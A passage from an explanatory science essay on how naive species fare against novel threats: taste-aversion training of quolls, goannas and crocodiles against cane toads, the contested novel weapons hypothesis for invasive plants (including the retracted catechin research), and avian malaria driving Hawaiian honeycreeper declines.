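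Kelly and Phillips propose moving toad-averse quolls into threatened populations before toads arrive, a strategy they call targeted gene flow. In an example population of 10,000, raising the toad-averse share from 1% to 10% would leave 1,000 survivors rather than 100 and cut the recovery time to about six years. In a population of 100, about ten quolls would survive, which is still precarious but gives them a chance of breeding.

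### Teaching quolls one at a time

Conservationists can also try to make predators ill before they meet a deadly toad. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, gave 31 captive young quolls a small dead toad containing thiabendazole, a drug that causes nausea. Another 31 received no training. The researchers put radio collars on all 62 and released them at five sites with toads.

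Toads killed at least five of the 17 untrained male quolls, some within hours, and two of the roughly 15 trained males. The two trained males may have attacked because a large, moving toad differs so much from the small dead one that had made them ill. The quolls came across toads quickly. The researchers followed 21 quolls and counted an average of about four adult toads along each animal's route.

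O'Donnell and colleagues estimated daily survival at 88% for trained males and 58% for untrained males, and at 94% for trained females and 84% for untrained females. These estimates are too low because they count some animals that left the area as deaths, but the gap between trained and untrained males is large. The benefit to females is less certain, because the researchers did not confirm that toads killed any female in either group. Untrained females were more cautious than males from the start.

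*Avoiding the last supper* (2017) used genetic parentage tests to show that some trained quolls released in Kakadu National Park had descendants that survived for several generations. Nobody had trained these descendants, so they may have inherited an aversion to toads, learned it from their mothers or acquired it by eating small toads.

### The quolls that dingoes killed

In 2015 conservationists brought 29 quolls to Kakadu from Astell Island, where quolls had lived without toads, cats or dingoes since 2003. *Out of the frying pan* (Jolly, Kelly and colleagues, 2018) reports that 22 of them received taste-aversion training and seven did not. Toads killed almost all of the seven within three days, even though toads had lived in Kakadu for 13 years. The trained quolls lived longer, and the researchers recorded some of them mating.

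Dingoes then killed many of the 29 trained quolls, even though all had received very basic training against predators. Jolly and colleagues point out that dingoes had killed many quolls in Kakadu before and may hunt better where fire has removed cover. Later tests showed that the island quolls had also lost their response to dingo scent. The release had no comparison group of mainland quolls, so it is unknown how much that loss added to the deaths. The release does show that an animal can learn to avoid one unfamiliar danger and remain vulnerable to another.

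### Why did baiting wild quolls fail?

Catching and training every quoll is impractical, so researchers developed toad-meat sausages containing thiabendazole for wild quolls to find. Indigo's thesis used a population model to examine when this might work. It found that baits would have to reach a high proportion of quolls before the toads arrived. Mothers would also have to pass their aversion to toads on to their young, because otherwise each new generation would be naive.

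*Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo 2023) reports the field test in the Kimberley from 2015 to 2017, in which three quoll populations received baits and four did not. Indigo's earlier thesis described populations at both baited and unbaited sites as going extinct. The 2023 analysis estimates that after toads arrived, quoll numbers fell by 94% at the baited sites and 65% at the unbaited ones.

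Probably few quolls were still averse to toads when it mattered, since most animals in Indigo's trials had lost their aversion within 120 days. She suggests that earlier studies that found longer-lasting effects may have included quolls with an inborn dislike of toads. The dose of thiabendazole may also have been too low. If so, some quolls may have learned that toad meat was safe to eat, which could explain why the baited populations did worse. But Indigo did not assign sites to the two groups at random, so the baited sites may already have been more dangerous. The result is strong evidence against using these baits as they were, but much weaker evidence that they harmed quolls.

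### Small toads as teachers

Live toads have worked better than toad-meat sausages for teaching goannas to avoid toads. Pettit and colleagues mention that yellow-spotted monitors trained on the sausages later ate toads. A sausage tastes like a toad but doesn't look or move like one, so a lizard may not connect the two.

In 2016 Georgia Ward-Fear and her colleagues used a fishing pole to offer small live toads to wild goannas, according to Australian Geographic's *Baby cane toads to teach goannas important lesson*. They then radio-tracked the lizards as the large toads at the invasion front arrived. In BusinessWorld's *Australian giant monitor lizards trained to avoid eating toxic toads*, Ward-Fear says that the trained lizards survived while the untrained ones soon died.

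The team next tested the method on whole populations, comparing three treated sites with four untreated ones. Scientific American reports that they released about 200,000 toad eggs, tadpoles and young toads ahead of the invasion, obtained from toads already living nearby. They counted goannas with cameras aimed at tins of sardines. According to Macquarie University's *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads*, goanna populations fell by up to 94% at the untreated sites. At the treated sites, populations at the end of the study were between 35% and 140% of their earlier size.

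A population at 35% of its earlier size has still lost about two-thirds of its animals, so the method did not work equally well everywhere. With only seven sites, differences in food or toad numbers may explain part of the contrast. Still, this is the best evidence that training can protect a whole population, because it agrees with the 2016 results for individual lizards. Goannas may also keep learning without further releases, since the young can meet small toads every year once toads breed at a site.

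### Did baiting save the crocodiles?

*Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* describes how researchers and Bunuba rangers set out 2,395 toad carcasses for freshwater crocodiles at four sites in the Kimberley. They had first removed the heads, glands and organs, and injected the legs with lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. Crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first day and 51% on the fifth.

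At one isolated waterhole, the crocodiles took 76% of the chicken baits on the fifth day but only 26% of the toad baits, so they were not refusing toad simply because they were full. However, the researchers did not test untreated toad meat, so some crocodiles may have learned to avoid the salty taste rather than toads.

Deaths are the more important measure. Rangers had counted deaths for several years at Danggu, a baited gorge, and the researchers compared these counts with those from Roundwater, a nearby group of unbaited pools.

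| Year | Dead crocodiles at Danggu (baited in 2021) | Dead crocodiles at Roundwater (never baited) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33% of the population) | no figure |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, of which 3 after baiting | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

The reported 95% fall in deaths at Danggu immediately after baiting is overstated, because it compares the three deaths in the last part of the 2021 season with those in whole earlier seasons. Only nine crocodiles died before or during the baiting that year, so deaths may already have been falling. In a fairer comparison, between the whole seasons of 2020 and 2022, the share of crocodiles dying still fell by nearly two-thirds at Danggu, while it rose at Roundwater. Baiting probably helped, but its effect is hard to measure with only one unbaited site of 20 to 30 crocodiles.

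At Bandilngan, another gorge, the researchers set baits in the year toads arrived and again a year later. They found four crocodiles that toads had killed before or during the first baiting and none afterwards. In the second year the crocodiles again took many toad baits at first, but stopped sooner. Some had apparently forgotten to avoid toads but relearned quickly, so the researchers recommend baiting for several years after toads arrive.

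Wild crocodiles can also come to avoid toads without baiting. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that crocodiles living with toads reject toad baits that naive crocodiles accept. As with the goannas, the cause could be learning, the deaths of less cautious animals, or both.

### Have the populations recovered?

Avoidance of toads has spread much further than population recovery. When Pettit and colleagues offered toad legs to goannas in areas with toads, none ate them, yet yellow-spotted monitors were still scarce at most sites with toads, even where toads had arrived decades earlier. Crocodiles on the Victoria River had not clearly recovered after 14 years, and northern quolls survive in only a few places with toads.

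Pettit and colleagues suggest that even goannas that have learned to avoid toads are at risk around the last pools of the dry season, because a single mistake can kill them.

Cats seem to have increased where toads removed the large goannas, and Doody warns that the two invaders together could do irreversible harm. Cats might then keep a quoll or goanna population from growing by eating its young or its prey, even if the population has evolved to avoid toads.

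Training is best done just before toads arrive, and there may still be time to do it on the Japanese island of Iriomote, where people have caught few cane toads so far. The 2026 study by Tobe and colleagues suggests that the island's endangered cat has no resistance to the toads' poison. Researchers could use that time to find out whether closely related captive cats learn to refuse toads, and how long they remember.

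## Do invasive plants win by using chemicals their neighbours have never met?

Through allelopathy, a plant can poison neighbours it never touches, whereas a cane toad's poison harms only animals that bite or swallow the toad. Chemicals from the plant's roots, leaves or litter may stunt other plants, stop their seeds from germinating or kill soil microbes those plants need.

Allelopathy might explain why some plants dominate the places they invade but not their native range. Diffuse knapweed, a Eurasian member of the daisy family, is rarely as abundant in its native range as in the western North American grasslands it has invaded. The usual explanation is that introduced plants have escaped the insects and diseases that held them back. Callaway and Ridenour (2004), in *Novel weapons*, accept this explanation for some invasions but not all. The release of 13 insect species in the United States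 failed to control spotted knapweed, a close relative of diffuse knapweed.

Callaway and Ridenour propose an alternative, the novel weapons hypothesis. They suggest that some invasive plants release chemicals that their old neighbours have evolved to tolerate but their new neighbours have not. These chemicals need not have evolved as poisons. They may help the plant take up phosphorus or protect its roots from microbes, and be toxic only to neighbours that have not evolved with them.

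The hypothesis predicts that an invader will do more chemical harm to plants from the invaded range than to plants from its home range, even when it is equally abundant in both. A chemical that harms both groups of plants equally may still help the invader, but it is not a novel weapon.

Callaway and Ridenour admitted in 2004 that there was little unambiguous evidence for the novel weapons hypothesis. Allelopathy also had a poor reputation among ecologists, and Hierro and Callaway concede in *Allelopathy and exotic plant invasion* that most early studies of invaders used controversial methods. Many invaders also spread slowly for years before they start to spread quickly, which would be surprising if their chemicals were already effective when they arrived.

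### Old neighbours and new ones

Most later studies follow the design that Callaway and Aschehoug (2000) used in *Invasive plants versus their new and old neighbors*. They collected seeds of diffuse knapweed and several grasses in the foothills of the Caucasus, where the species grow together, and grew the knapweed in pots with either these grasses or closely related North American ones. Some pots also contained activated carbon, a form of charcoal that binds many organic chemicals and should therefore remove a root poison.

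Suppose an American grass weighs 10 grams alone, 4 beside knapweed, and 7 beside knapweed with carbon. Knapweed's chemicals would then account for 3 of the 6 grams lost, and competition for water, light and nutrients for the rest. If a Caucasian grass weighs 6 grams beside knapweed with or without carbon, the chemicals do not harm it. Together, these results would suggest that the chemicals are a novel weapon. If carbon instead added 3 grams to both grasses, the chemicals would be harming both equally, so there would be no evidence that their novelty matters.

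The real results resembled the first pattern. In Callaway and Ridenour's summary, knapweed suppressed the American grasses about 70% more than the Caucasian ones. Carbon greatly reduced the harm to the American grasses but not to the Caucasian ones. But knapweed also reduced the American grasses' uptake of phosphorus, and carbon did not change that, so some of knapweed's advantage may have come from competition for nutrients rather than from poison.

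### How carbon can mislead

Besides removing poisons, activated carbon can add nutrients to the pot and bind substances that plants release to free phosphorus from the soil. In the example above, the American grass gained 3 grams beside knapweed when carbon was added. If carbon also raised the weight of the grass growing alone from 10 to 13 grams, that gain would not be evidence of a poison. Researchers therefore need pots with carbon and no invader, and need to know whether carbon feeds some species more than others.

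Even if carbon's effect is real, it may explain only part of an invader's success. In *The relative importance of allelopathy in interference*, Ridenour and Callaway grew spotted knapweed with a native fescue grass in sand. The fescue grew 85% larger when the sand contained carbon, but the knapweed still outperformed it.

Results also vary within the genus. *No evidence for root mediated allelopathy in Centaurea solstitialis* (2007) reports that substances from the roots of yellow star-thistle, another relative of the knapweeds that has invaded California, harmed a native Californian plant less than substances from maize roots did. Maize is a useful comparison because it is not thought to invade grassland by poisoning its neighbours.

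### The catechin claim

Spotted knapweed became the best-known example because researchers seemed to have found the chemical it used as a weapon. In 2002 Harsh Bais, Jorge Vivanco and colleagues at Colorado State University reported that its roots release large amounts of catechin. They also reported that one of the chemical's two mirror-image forms, (−)-catechin, was toxic to plants, while the other acted against microbes.

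The next year, *Allelopathy and exotic plant invasion*, a paper in *Science* by Bais, Vepachedu and colleagues, presented evidence that knapweed displaces native plants by releasing (−)-catechin. The team reported that natural concentrations of the chemical stopped native species from germinating and growing in field soil. They also found that European grasses were more resistant to it than American grasses of the same genus, as the novel weapons hypothesis predicts. *The New York Times* called catechin the "lethal weapon of a killer weed", and a company licensed one of the team's root chemicals as a herbicide.

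Other researchers could not find enough catechin to confirm its importance. Brunk, Marrs and colleagues (2005), in *New techniques and findings in the study of a candidate allelochemical*, measured the catechin that individual plants released into liquid and found up to about 100 times less than earlier studies had reported. Blair, Nissen and colleagues (2006), in *A lack of evidence for an ecological role of the putative allelochemical*, then tested soil from three sites long infested by knapweed and concluded that their results cast doubt on catechin's importance. They also found that soil moisture strongly affects whether catechin breaks down quickly or persists.

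In 2007 Perry, Thelen and colleagues, in *Concentrations of the allelochemical (±)-catechin in Centaurea maculosa soils*, tried to resolve the conflicting measurements. They concluded that high concentrations rarely occur in knapweed soil, which weakened the case that catechin drives the invasion. Vivanco, Callaway and Ridenour, some of the hypothesis's main supporters, co-wrote the paper. The team also found catechin in blanks, samples that should have contained none, and pointed out that the earlier soil studies had not used such controls.

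### Fabricated data

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded some of the work, investigated. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2015) omits the names of people, plants and chemicals, but Retraction Watch's *NSF investigation of high-profile plant retractions ends in two debarments* (2015) identified Bais and Vivanco by matching the memorandum to published corrections.

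According to the memorandum, a colleague prepared samples in October 2004 without telling the laboratories what was in them. Bais reported catechin in two samples that had none, while a second laboratory got every sample right. The university concluded that Bais had intentionally fabricated data and that Vivanco had recklessly continued to use them. NSF found that both had committed research misconduct and, after they appealed, barred each from most federal funding for a year. In its final letter to Bais, NSF described his misconduct as not intentional. Retraction Watch reports that Bais denies all the allegations and says at least 20 other papers show that knapweed releases catechin and that it is toxic. Vivanco said that he had cooperated fully and that the process had corrected the literature.

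Those 20 papers may well be right about toxicity without showing that invasive plants win by using novel chemicals, because a plant can release a toxic chemical in amounts too small to harm its neighbours.

The 2002 paper has been retracted, as has a 2003 paper on catechin's effects, which two of its three authors withdrew. According to the retraction notice (Weir, Bais and Vivanco 2009, *Intraspecific and Interspecific Interactions Mediated by a Phytotoxin, (-)-Catechin*), the catechin the team measured may not have come from plants. Some of the catechin they bought also contained the weedkiller 2,4-D, which makes the toxicity tests "meaningless".

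The *Science* paper was corrected in 2010 but has not been retracted. In the correction, the team said it had reconfirmed catechin's reported effects. The NSF Office of Inspector General criticised the correction for omitting that the team had used a cheaper mixture of both forms of catechin while reporting pure (−)-catechin. The omission matters because the other form later proved toxic to plants too. By January 2014, other researchers had cited the paper in 394 publications.

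The investigation probably affects the research on diffuse knapweed as well. In 2004 Vivanco, Bais and colleagues reported that the plant's weapon was 8-hydroxyquinoline, a compound not previously reported as a natural product. One of the memorandum's unnamed compounds closely fits this description. Carbon dating indicated that a sample supposedly extracted from the plant had been made from petrochemicals, which are so old that their carbon-14 has decayed. An independent group reported the compound in the plant in 2008, but at concentrations 10,000 to 100,000 times lower. Callaway and Aschehoug's experiment does not depend on any of this, because they used living plants and did not need to know which chemical was responsible.

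### Catechin in two grasslands

In *Root exudate is allelopathic in invaded community but not in native community*, Thorpe, Thelen and colleagues (2009) applied catechin to plants in the field in Montana, which spotted knapweed has invaded, and in Romania, where it is native. Neither Bais nor Vivanco was an author. Catechin reduced the growth of native plants in Montana in each of two years, though in one year the effect on leaf growth varied between species. The plants in Romania showed no effect.

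This is the right comparison for a novel weapon, and the researchers made it in the field. However, they applied the catechin themselves, so the experiment shows how plants respond to a dose but not whether knapweed roots release that much. Romanian plants may also have escaped harm because catechin broke down faster in their soil, not because they tolerate it. Blair and colleagues' finding about soil moisture makes this plausible. Measuring catechin in the soil for several days after each application would help separate the two explanations.

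Soil complicates much of this research. *Taking Ecological Function Seriously* argues that a chemical that stunts seedlings on filter paper may do nothing in the ground, where microbes digest it and it sticks to soil particles. Its three examples of insufficient evidence include catechin and 8-hydroxyquinoline.

### Garlic mustard and the fungi

Garlic mustard, a European herb that now covers the floor of many North American forests, seemed to harm its neighbours indirectly. Most forest plants depend on mycorrhizal fungi, which live in their roots and supply them with nutrients, but garlic mustard does not. An earlier study had reported that a single garlic mustard seedling in a small pot eliminated the fungi and reduced the growth of young sugar maples by more than 75%.

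Callaway, Cipollini and colleagues (2008), in *Novel weapons*, tested whether the effect was stronger abroad. They collected forest soil from four places in the United States and two in Europe, grew garlic mustard in half of each soil for six months, and left the other half unplanted. They then removed the garlic mustard and sowed plants native to each region. Garlic mustard had suppressed the fungi far more in American soils, and American plants that rely on the fungi suffered badly, while their European relatives were only weakly affected.

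Garlic mustard could also have harmed the later plants by using up nutrients, so the researchers fertilised every pot. In a second experiment, they added leaf extracts to soils from six sites on each continent. They chose a dose at least ten times weaker than the doses earlier studies had found harmful. Nobody had measured the chemicals in soil around garlic mustard, so they estimated a realistic dose from oilseed rape, a relative.

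Later work suggested that garlic mustard's chemical weapon weakens over time. Researchers compared dried specimens from populations of different ages and found that plants from older populations contained less of the glucosinolates, the chemicals that give mustard its sharp taste. One explanation was that native fungi had evolved resistance, so the chemicals were no longer worth the resources needed to make them. Another was that garlic mustard plants in dense old stands compete mainly with one another, so a plant gains no advantage by poisoning fungi that none of them needs.

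A Canadian team set out to find the genes behind these differences, but in 2025 it reported results that undermined the whole account. Colautti's *Glucosinolates are probably not novel weapons that promote invasion by Alliaria petiolata* summarises them. The team grew garlic mustard from 22 North American sources in a glasshouse and in the field. Sugar maples grew well in pots with living garlic mustard, contrary to the earlier report. Garlic mustard families that made more glucosinolates were weaker competitors against both their own species and others. The chemicals probably defend the plant against insects instead.

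This is strong evidence that glucosinolates do not drive the invasion. It does not directly refute the 2008 experiments, because Callaway and colleagues attributed the damage to flavonoids, a different group of chemicals. The healthy maples challenge those experiments more directly, because a living plant releases all its chemicals at once. Different soils or fungi might explain why one team's maples failed and the other's thrived, but nobody can tell until both teams, or a third, repeat the experiment in the same soils.

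Garlic mustard's effect on seeds does not fit the hypothesis neatly either. Callaway and Ridenour describe an experiment by Prati and Bossdorf in which North American garlic mustard greatly reduced the germination of an American wildflower but did not affect a European relative. European garlic mustard reduced the germination of both by similar amounts. If the European wildflower had evolved tolerance, it should have tolerated European garlic mustard too.

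### A better case from the tropics

*Chromolaena odorata*, a shrubby plant from the tropical Americas, makes odoratin, a chemical that chemists have not found in any other plant. The plant was more than 85 times denser at three sites in China, where it is invasive, than at three sites in Mexico, where it is native. The number of native plant species was 41% lower beneath it in China, but no lower beneath it in Mexico. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Integrating novel chemical weapons and evolutionarily increased competitive ability*, tested whether chemicals could explain the difference.

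They grew plants from both ranges in a garden in China for two years and collected the soil around the roots. In this soil they sowed four species they classed as native to China and four they classed as native to Mexico, with and without activated carbon. They compared germination and seedling length like this:

effect = (result without carbon − result with carbon) / result with carbon

If seedlings averaged 30 millimetres without carbon and 40 with it, the effect would be −25%. The team used purified carbon to limit added nutrients. They also measured germination, which should depend less on those nutrients because a seed carries its own food.

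Soil from invasive plants harmed the Chinese species more than the Mexican ones. Plants from the invaded range also contained more odoratin than plants from the Americas. In a separate garden in Mexico, the plants from the invaded range were better competitors but no larger, which suggests that their advantage did not come from size. These results fit Callaway and Ridenour's 2004 prediction that if a chemical works better abroad, the plants that make the most of it should leave the most offspring there.

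The evidence for *Chromolaena* is stronger than for spotted knapweed, but the study tested only eight species, and at least two look misclassified. The team counted *Galinsoga parviflora* as Chinese, although it originally came from the Americas, and the ox-eye daisy as Mexican, although it came from Europe. Such errors would be more likely to hide a real difference than to create one, but they show how much the result depends on a few species. The soil experiment also did not test odoratin on its own, so another chemical may be responsible.

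### Do the surviving natives evolve resistance?

If plants can evolve tolerance of a neighbour's chemicals, natives that survive an invasion should become harder to poison. Callaway and Ridenour compare this to weeds evolving resistance to herbicides. They note that close relatives from different continents can differ in sensitivity to a chemical, while distantly related plants from the same region can be similarly sensitive. This suggests that plants evolved their tolerance fairly recently, and that invaded populations could evolve it too.

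The evidence from garlic mustard is suggestive but hard to interpret. *Gradients in invader allelochemistry determine native plant growth and restoration strategies* reports that red oak seedlings planted at eight invaded sites in Illinois grew faster where garlic mustard had been present longer and made less of its chemicals. Adding soil microbes helped the oaks most where the garlic mustard populations were younger or more toxic. The seedlings were newly planted, so they could not have evolved resistance at these sites. They grew faster either because the invader had become less harmful or because the soil community had recovered or adapted.

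A decline in harm can therefore have at least three causes: natives evolve resistance, the soil community changes, or the invader makes less of the harmful chemicals. As with black snakes and cane toads, researchers can begin to tell these apart by raising descendants of experienced and inexperienced natives under the same conditions. They would collect seeds from invaded ground and from similar ground nearby that the invader has never reached, grow one generation in a garden to remove the effects of the mother's condition, and expose the next generation to the invader. If plants from invaded ground grew better than the others beside the invader, but not beside a harmless competitor, that would be good evidence that they had evolved resistance to the invader. Adding carbon would help to show whether they resist its chemicals specifically.

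Evolution is also likely to be slow in long-lived natives, since an oak that germinated before the invasion may still be standing.

### What do the reviews find?

Reviews mostly favour the hypothesis, but they suggest more independent evidence than there is. *Resource competition in plant invasions* states that chemical effects are generally greater in the introduced range. Most of the papers it cites for this have Callaway as an author, and two of them are reviews or statements of the hypothesis rather than new experiments. *Above–belowground interactions govern the course and impact of biological invasions* is more cautious, finding limited evidence that chemicals new to soil-borne enemies explain invasions, though it considers effects on mycorrhizal fungi more promising.

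Some reviews also repeat discredited claims. *Understanding the Influence of Secondary Metabolites in Plant Invasion Strategies* still presents the 2003 work on catechin as "compelling evidence" that knapweed displaces native plants by poisoning them.

In *Meta-analytic evidence that allelopathy may increase the success and impact of invasive grasses*, Singh and Daehler (2023) pooled studies of grasses to test the novel weapons hypothesis, asking whether introduced grasses harm native plants more than native grasses do. This comparison is useful for judging the danger from introduced grasses, but it is a weak test of novelty because those grasses might be more toxic to all plants, including their neighbours at home. The stricter test compares one invader's effects on plants from its native and introduced ranges, and far fewer studies have done that.

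How a plant behaves in its native range can also be evidence against the novel weapons explanation. *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* cites the Mexican sunflower, *Tithonia diversifolia*, as a plant with novel weapons, but also reports that it forms dense stands both in its native Central American range and abroad. Its chemicals may well harm its neighbours, but plants that have long grown alongside it seem to fare badly too.

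### Harm without novelty

Researchers have often shown, at least in pots, that an invader's chemicals can harm other plants, but much less often that the harm depends on those plants having no history with the chemical. A convincing case needs an identified chemical, enough of it in natural soil, and greater harm to unfamiliar neighbours than to familiar ones. None of the plants discussed here meets all three conditions. Diffuse knapweed and *Chromolaena* come closest, because living plants or the soil around them did more harm to the unfamiliar species. For spotted knapweed, there is field evidence of greater sensitivity in Montana but no good evidence that the soil contains enough of the chemical. Researchers dispute whether living garlic mustard does the damage at all.

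Novel chemistry seems to be common among successful invaders. Callaway and colleagues cite a comparison in which highly invasive introduced plants were more likely than other introduced plants to contain potent chemicals unknown in North American natives. Such chemicals might help the invaders mainly by deterring insects, as glucosinolates probably do in garlic mustard. In that case, the insects would be naive to the chemicals, rather than the neighbouring plants.

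## What happens when a new disease reaches hosts with no history of it?

A pathogen, unlike a toad's poison or a plant's root toxin, multiplies inside its host and spreads to others, so a single infected arrival can start an epidemic.

Every young animal has individual naivety to disease. Its immune system needs days or weeks to respond to a pathogen it has never met, and the pathogen multiplies in the meantime. Populations can also have evolutionary naivety. Where a disease has killed animals for many generations, the survivors have passed on gene variants that help against it, but these variants may be rare or missing where the disease has never occurred. Animals can also be naive in their behaviour. A bird that sleeps with its bill and feet tucked into its feathers exposes less bare skin to mosquitoes, but this has no benefit on an island without them.

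A host can survive infection through resistance, which limits the number of parasites, or through tolerance, which limits the harm they do. For example, a mosquito might infect two birds with malaria, which destroys red blood cells. One bird limits the infection to 1% of its red cells. The infection reaches 20% in the other, but that bird replaces the lost cells quickly and keeps eating. Both live, but the second is much more likely to infect the next mosquito that bites it. Tolerance can therefore endanger a host's neighbours, which resistance tends to protect.

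### Mosquitoes first, malaria later

The Hawaiian honeycreepers are a group of more than 50 species and subspecies of forest bird, all descended from one finch that reached the islands several million years ago. They evolved without mosquitoes or malaria. Ships brought the southern house mosquito in 1826, but researchers did not find malaria parasites in native birds until the late 1930s, according to *Transcriptome assembly and differential gene expression of the invasive avian malaria parasite*. *Transcriptional response of individual Hawaiian Culex quinquefasciatus mosquitoes* reports that nobody confirmed malaria as a cause of death in native birds until the 1950s. The disease could spread among the birds only once both the mosquito and the parasite were present.

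By the late 1800s, several once-widespread honeycreepers had become extremely rare below 900 metres, even in forest that looked undisturbed. In 1968 the biologist Richard Warner blamed introduced disease. Savidge's experiments ruled out this explanation on Guam, but it has held up much better in Hawaii. The early history is still uncertain. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* points out that nobody observed the epidemics supposed to have emptied the lowlands. If malaria arrived only in the twentieth century, something else must have caused the first declines. Possible causes include rats, cattle and avian pox, a virus that mosquitoes also carry.

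For *The Epizootiology and Ecological Significance of Malaria in Hawaiian Land Birds* (1986), Charles van Riper and colleagues caught birds and mosquitoes at sites from sea level to the tree line on Mauna Loa, a volcano on Hawaiʻi Island. Mosquitoes were common in the lowlands and native birds at high elevations, and malaria was worst in between, where the two overlapped. They also infected captive birds and found that native species were more susceptible than introduced ones. *Genetic structure along an elevational gradient in Hawaiian honeycreepers* credits this work with explaining why native birds were missing from low, warm forest.

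In later experiments, Carter Atkinson and colleagues (1995), in *Wildlife Disease and Conservation in Hawaii*, exposed the ʻiʻiwi, a scarlet honeycreeper, to infected mosquitoes. Malaria killed 90% of the birds bitten once and all of those bitten several times. Nutmeg mannikins, an introduced Asian finch, did not become infected. In similar experiments, published in 2000, malaria killed 65% of Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi, a small green honeycreeper, and 63% of young ʻapapane, a crimson one. The groups were small and captivity is stressful, but uninfected ʻiʻiwi survived much better. A sick wild bird must also find food and stay warm, so these figures may understate the danger.

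Hawaii is an extreme case. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* cites a list of 18 bird extinctions or local disappearances that researchers have blamed at least partly on disease, and 16 of them are Hawaiian. New Zealand's native birds have fared better so far. Gulliver, Hunter and colleagues (2022), in *The Pathology of Fatal Avian Malaria*, write that malaria was first found there in introduced blackbirds in the 1920s, but that reports of native bird deaths over the past three decades have been sporadic.

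### A refuge that depends on temperature

The malaria parasite has to develop inside a mosquito before the mosquito can pass it on, and it develops slowly in the cold. LaPointe, Goff and Atkinson (2010), in *Thermal Constraints to the Sporogonic Development and Altitudinal Distribution of Avian Malaria*, estimated that development stops at about 13°C. Above that, at a steady temperature of T degrees, it takes roughly

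days = 86 / (T − 13)

The parasite takes about 12 days to develop inside a mosquito at 20°C, 22 days at 17°C, and 43 days at 15°C, by which time most mosquitoes have died. Warmth also helps the mosquitoes breed. Slight warming can therefore turn a safe forest deadly with little visible change in the forest.

*Modeling Future Conservation of Hawaiian Honeycreepers by Mosquito Management* describes constant malaria transmission in warm lowlands, seasonal epidemics at middle elevations and very little malaria at high elevations. Several species now survive only at high elevations. In 2019, conservationists moved kiwikiu, a rare Maui honeycreeper, to a restored forest at Nakula, which Elepaio (2025) describes as a former part of that refuge. Mosquitoes had already reached the forest, and malaria killed most of the released birds within weeks.

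The refuge is not shrinking everywhere. In *Hakalau's moving castle*, Hunt, Kendall and colleagues (2026) found signs that disease-free habitat was being lost below 1,700 metres in one reserve on Hawaiʻi Island. Above 1,900 metres, nearly all species had increased, probably because people had replanted the forest there. Replanting at that height is impossible on Kauaʻi, where the highest peak is about 1,600 metres.

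### The ʻamakihi that live with malaria

Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi have returned to lowland forest where mosquitoes bite all year. *The effect of isolation, fragmentation, and population bottlenecks on song structure* reports that these lowland birds differ genetically from upland ʻamakihi. This suggests that they descend largely from a few birds that survived in the lowlands, rather than from upland birds that moved down. If so, their recovery is one of the better examples of evolutionary rescue in the wild.

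Atkinson, Saili and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental Evidence for Evolved Tolerance to Avian Malaria*, infected ʻamakihi from both elevations. Fewer of the lowland birds died, and they lost less weight and kept eating. They carried about as many parasites as the upland birds, so they were tolerant of the infection rather than resistant to it. Raising young from both populations in captivity would be a stronger test of whether the birds inherit this difference, as it was for the quolls. *Evolution of Resistance to Avian Malaria Infection in an Endemic Hawaiian Honeycreeper*, published in 2026, argues for resistance in a honeycreeper. It also explains that evolution might not act mainly on immune genes, because an immune response burdens the host, which can sometimes do better by managing an infection in other ways.

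Other honeycreepers have not recovered in the same way. If malaria kills nine ʻiʻiwi in ten, few are left to breed, and the survivors may have been lucky rather than genetically different. The cool refuge may also have slowed the evolution of resistance. It kept species alive, but birds that were never exposed to the parasite gained no defence against it, and their young could carry susceptible genes back downhill.

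### Kauaʻi in 2025 and 2026

The US Fish and Wildlife Service's *Saving Kauaʻi Forest Birds* lists 39 of the 56 known honeycreeper species as extinct and 11 of the remaining 17 as endangered or threatened. The latest species lost from the wild is the ʻakikiki, a small grey-and-white bird found only on Kauaʻi. Field biologists last saw one, a female they called Pakele, on 29 August 2025. According to the Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project, she had made 13 known nesting attempts, her first mate had died and her second had disappeared.

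Maui Now's *Avian malaria linked to loss of ʻakikiki in wild, new research says* (2026) describes a study of the ʻakikiki from 2015 to 2022, in which nesting success stayed fairly steady while adult survival fell sharply. Steady nesting cannot offset a large fall in adult survival. For example, if 80% of adults survive each year, a pair must add 0.4 new breeding birds a year to keep the population stable. If only 40% survive, the pair must add 1.2, three times as many. The study did not document each bird's death from malaria, but infections rose as the adults disappeared, and a predator that raided nests would have lowered nesting success.

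The other Kauaʻi species are close behind. In July 2026, Bret Mossman, who coordinates forest bird work for the state, told the county council that mosquito numbers had surged on the island's high plateau from late 2025 (Kauai Now, *State races to save Kauaʻi’s endangered forest birds*). He thought the ʻakekeʻe might be down to one wild female. By October the official estimate was a few birds, so the July figure was probably slightly too low. Bender (2026) reports in *Native birds suffer dramatic decline on Kauaʻi* that the ʻanianiau and the Kauaʻi ʻamakihi fell from thousands in 2023 to hundreds. The Kauaʻi ʻamakihi is a close relative of the bird that tolerates malaria on Hawaiʻi Island, so tolerance in one species does not guarantee that its relatives will tolerate the disease.

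Captive birds are not entirely safe either. Mossman counted 41 captive ʻakikiki in July. In August an unexplained illness struck the Maui breeding centre, and Maui Now's *Sudden and unexplained illness in honeycreepers reported at Maui Bird Conservation Center* (2026) reports that initial tests ruled out malaria and bird flu. By September there were 31 captive ʻakikiki. The state also planned to move about 20 wild birds of other species to higher forest on Hawaiʻi Island. In late November, Schneck's *Some Hawaiian Birds Face Extinction as Mosquitoes Spread Avian Malaria* (2026) still described this approach as an open question.

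### Mosquitoes that cannot breed

The main hope for the wild birds was the incompatible insect technique. Technicians rear and release male mosquitoes carrying a strain of *Wolbachia*, a common bacterium, that is incompatible with the strain in wild females. When these males mate with wild females, the eggs do not hatch. Male mosquitoes do not bite, so releasing them does not spread disease. If incompatible males outnumber wild ones by nine to one and compete equally well for mates, about 90% of matings fail.

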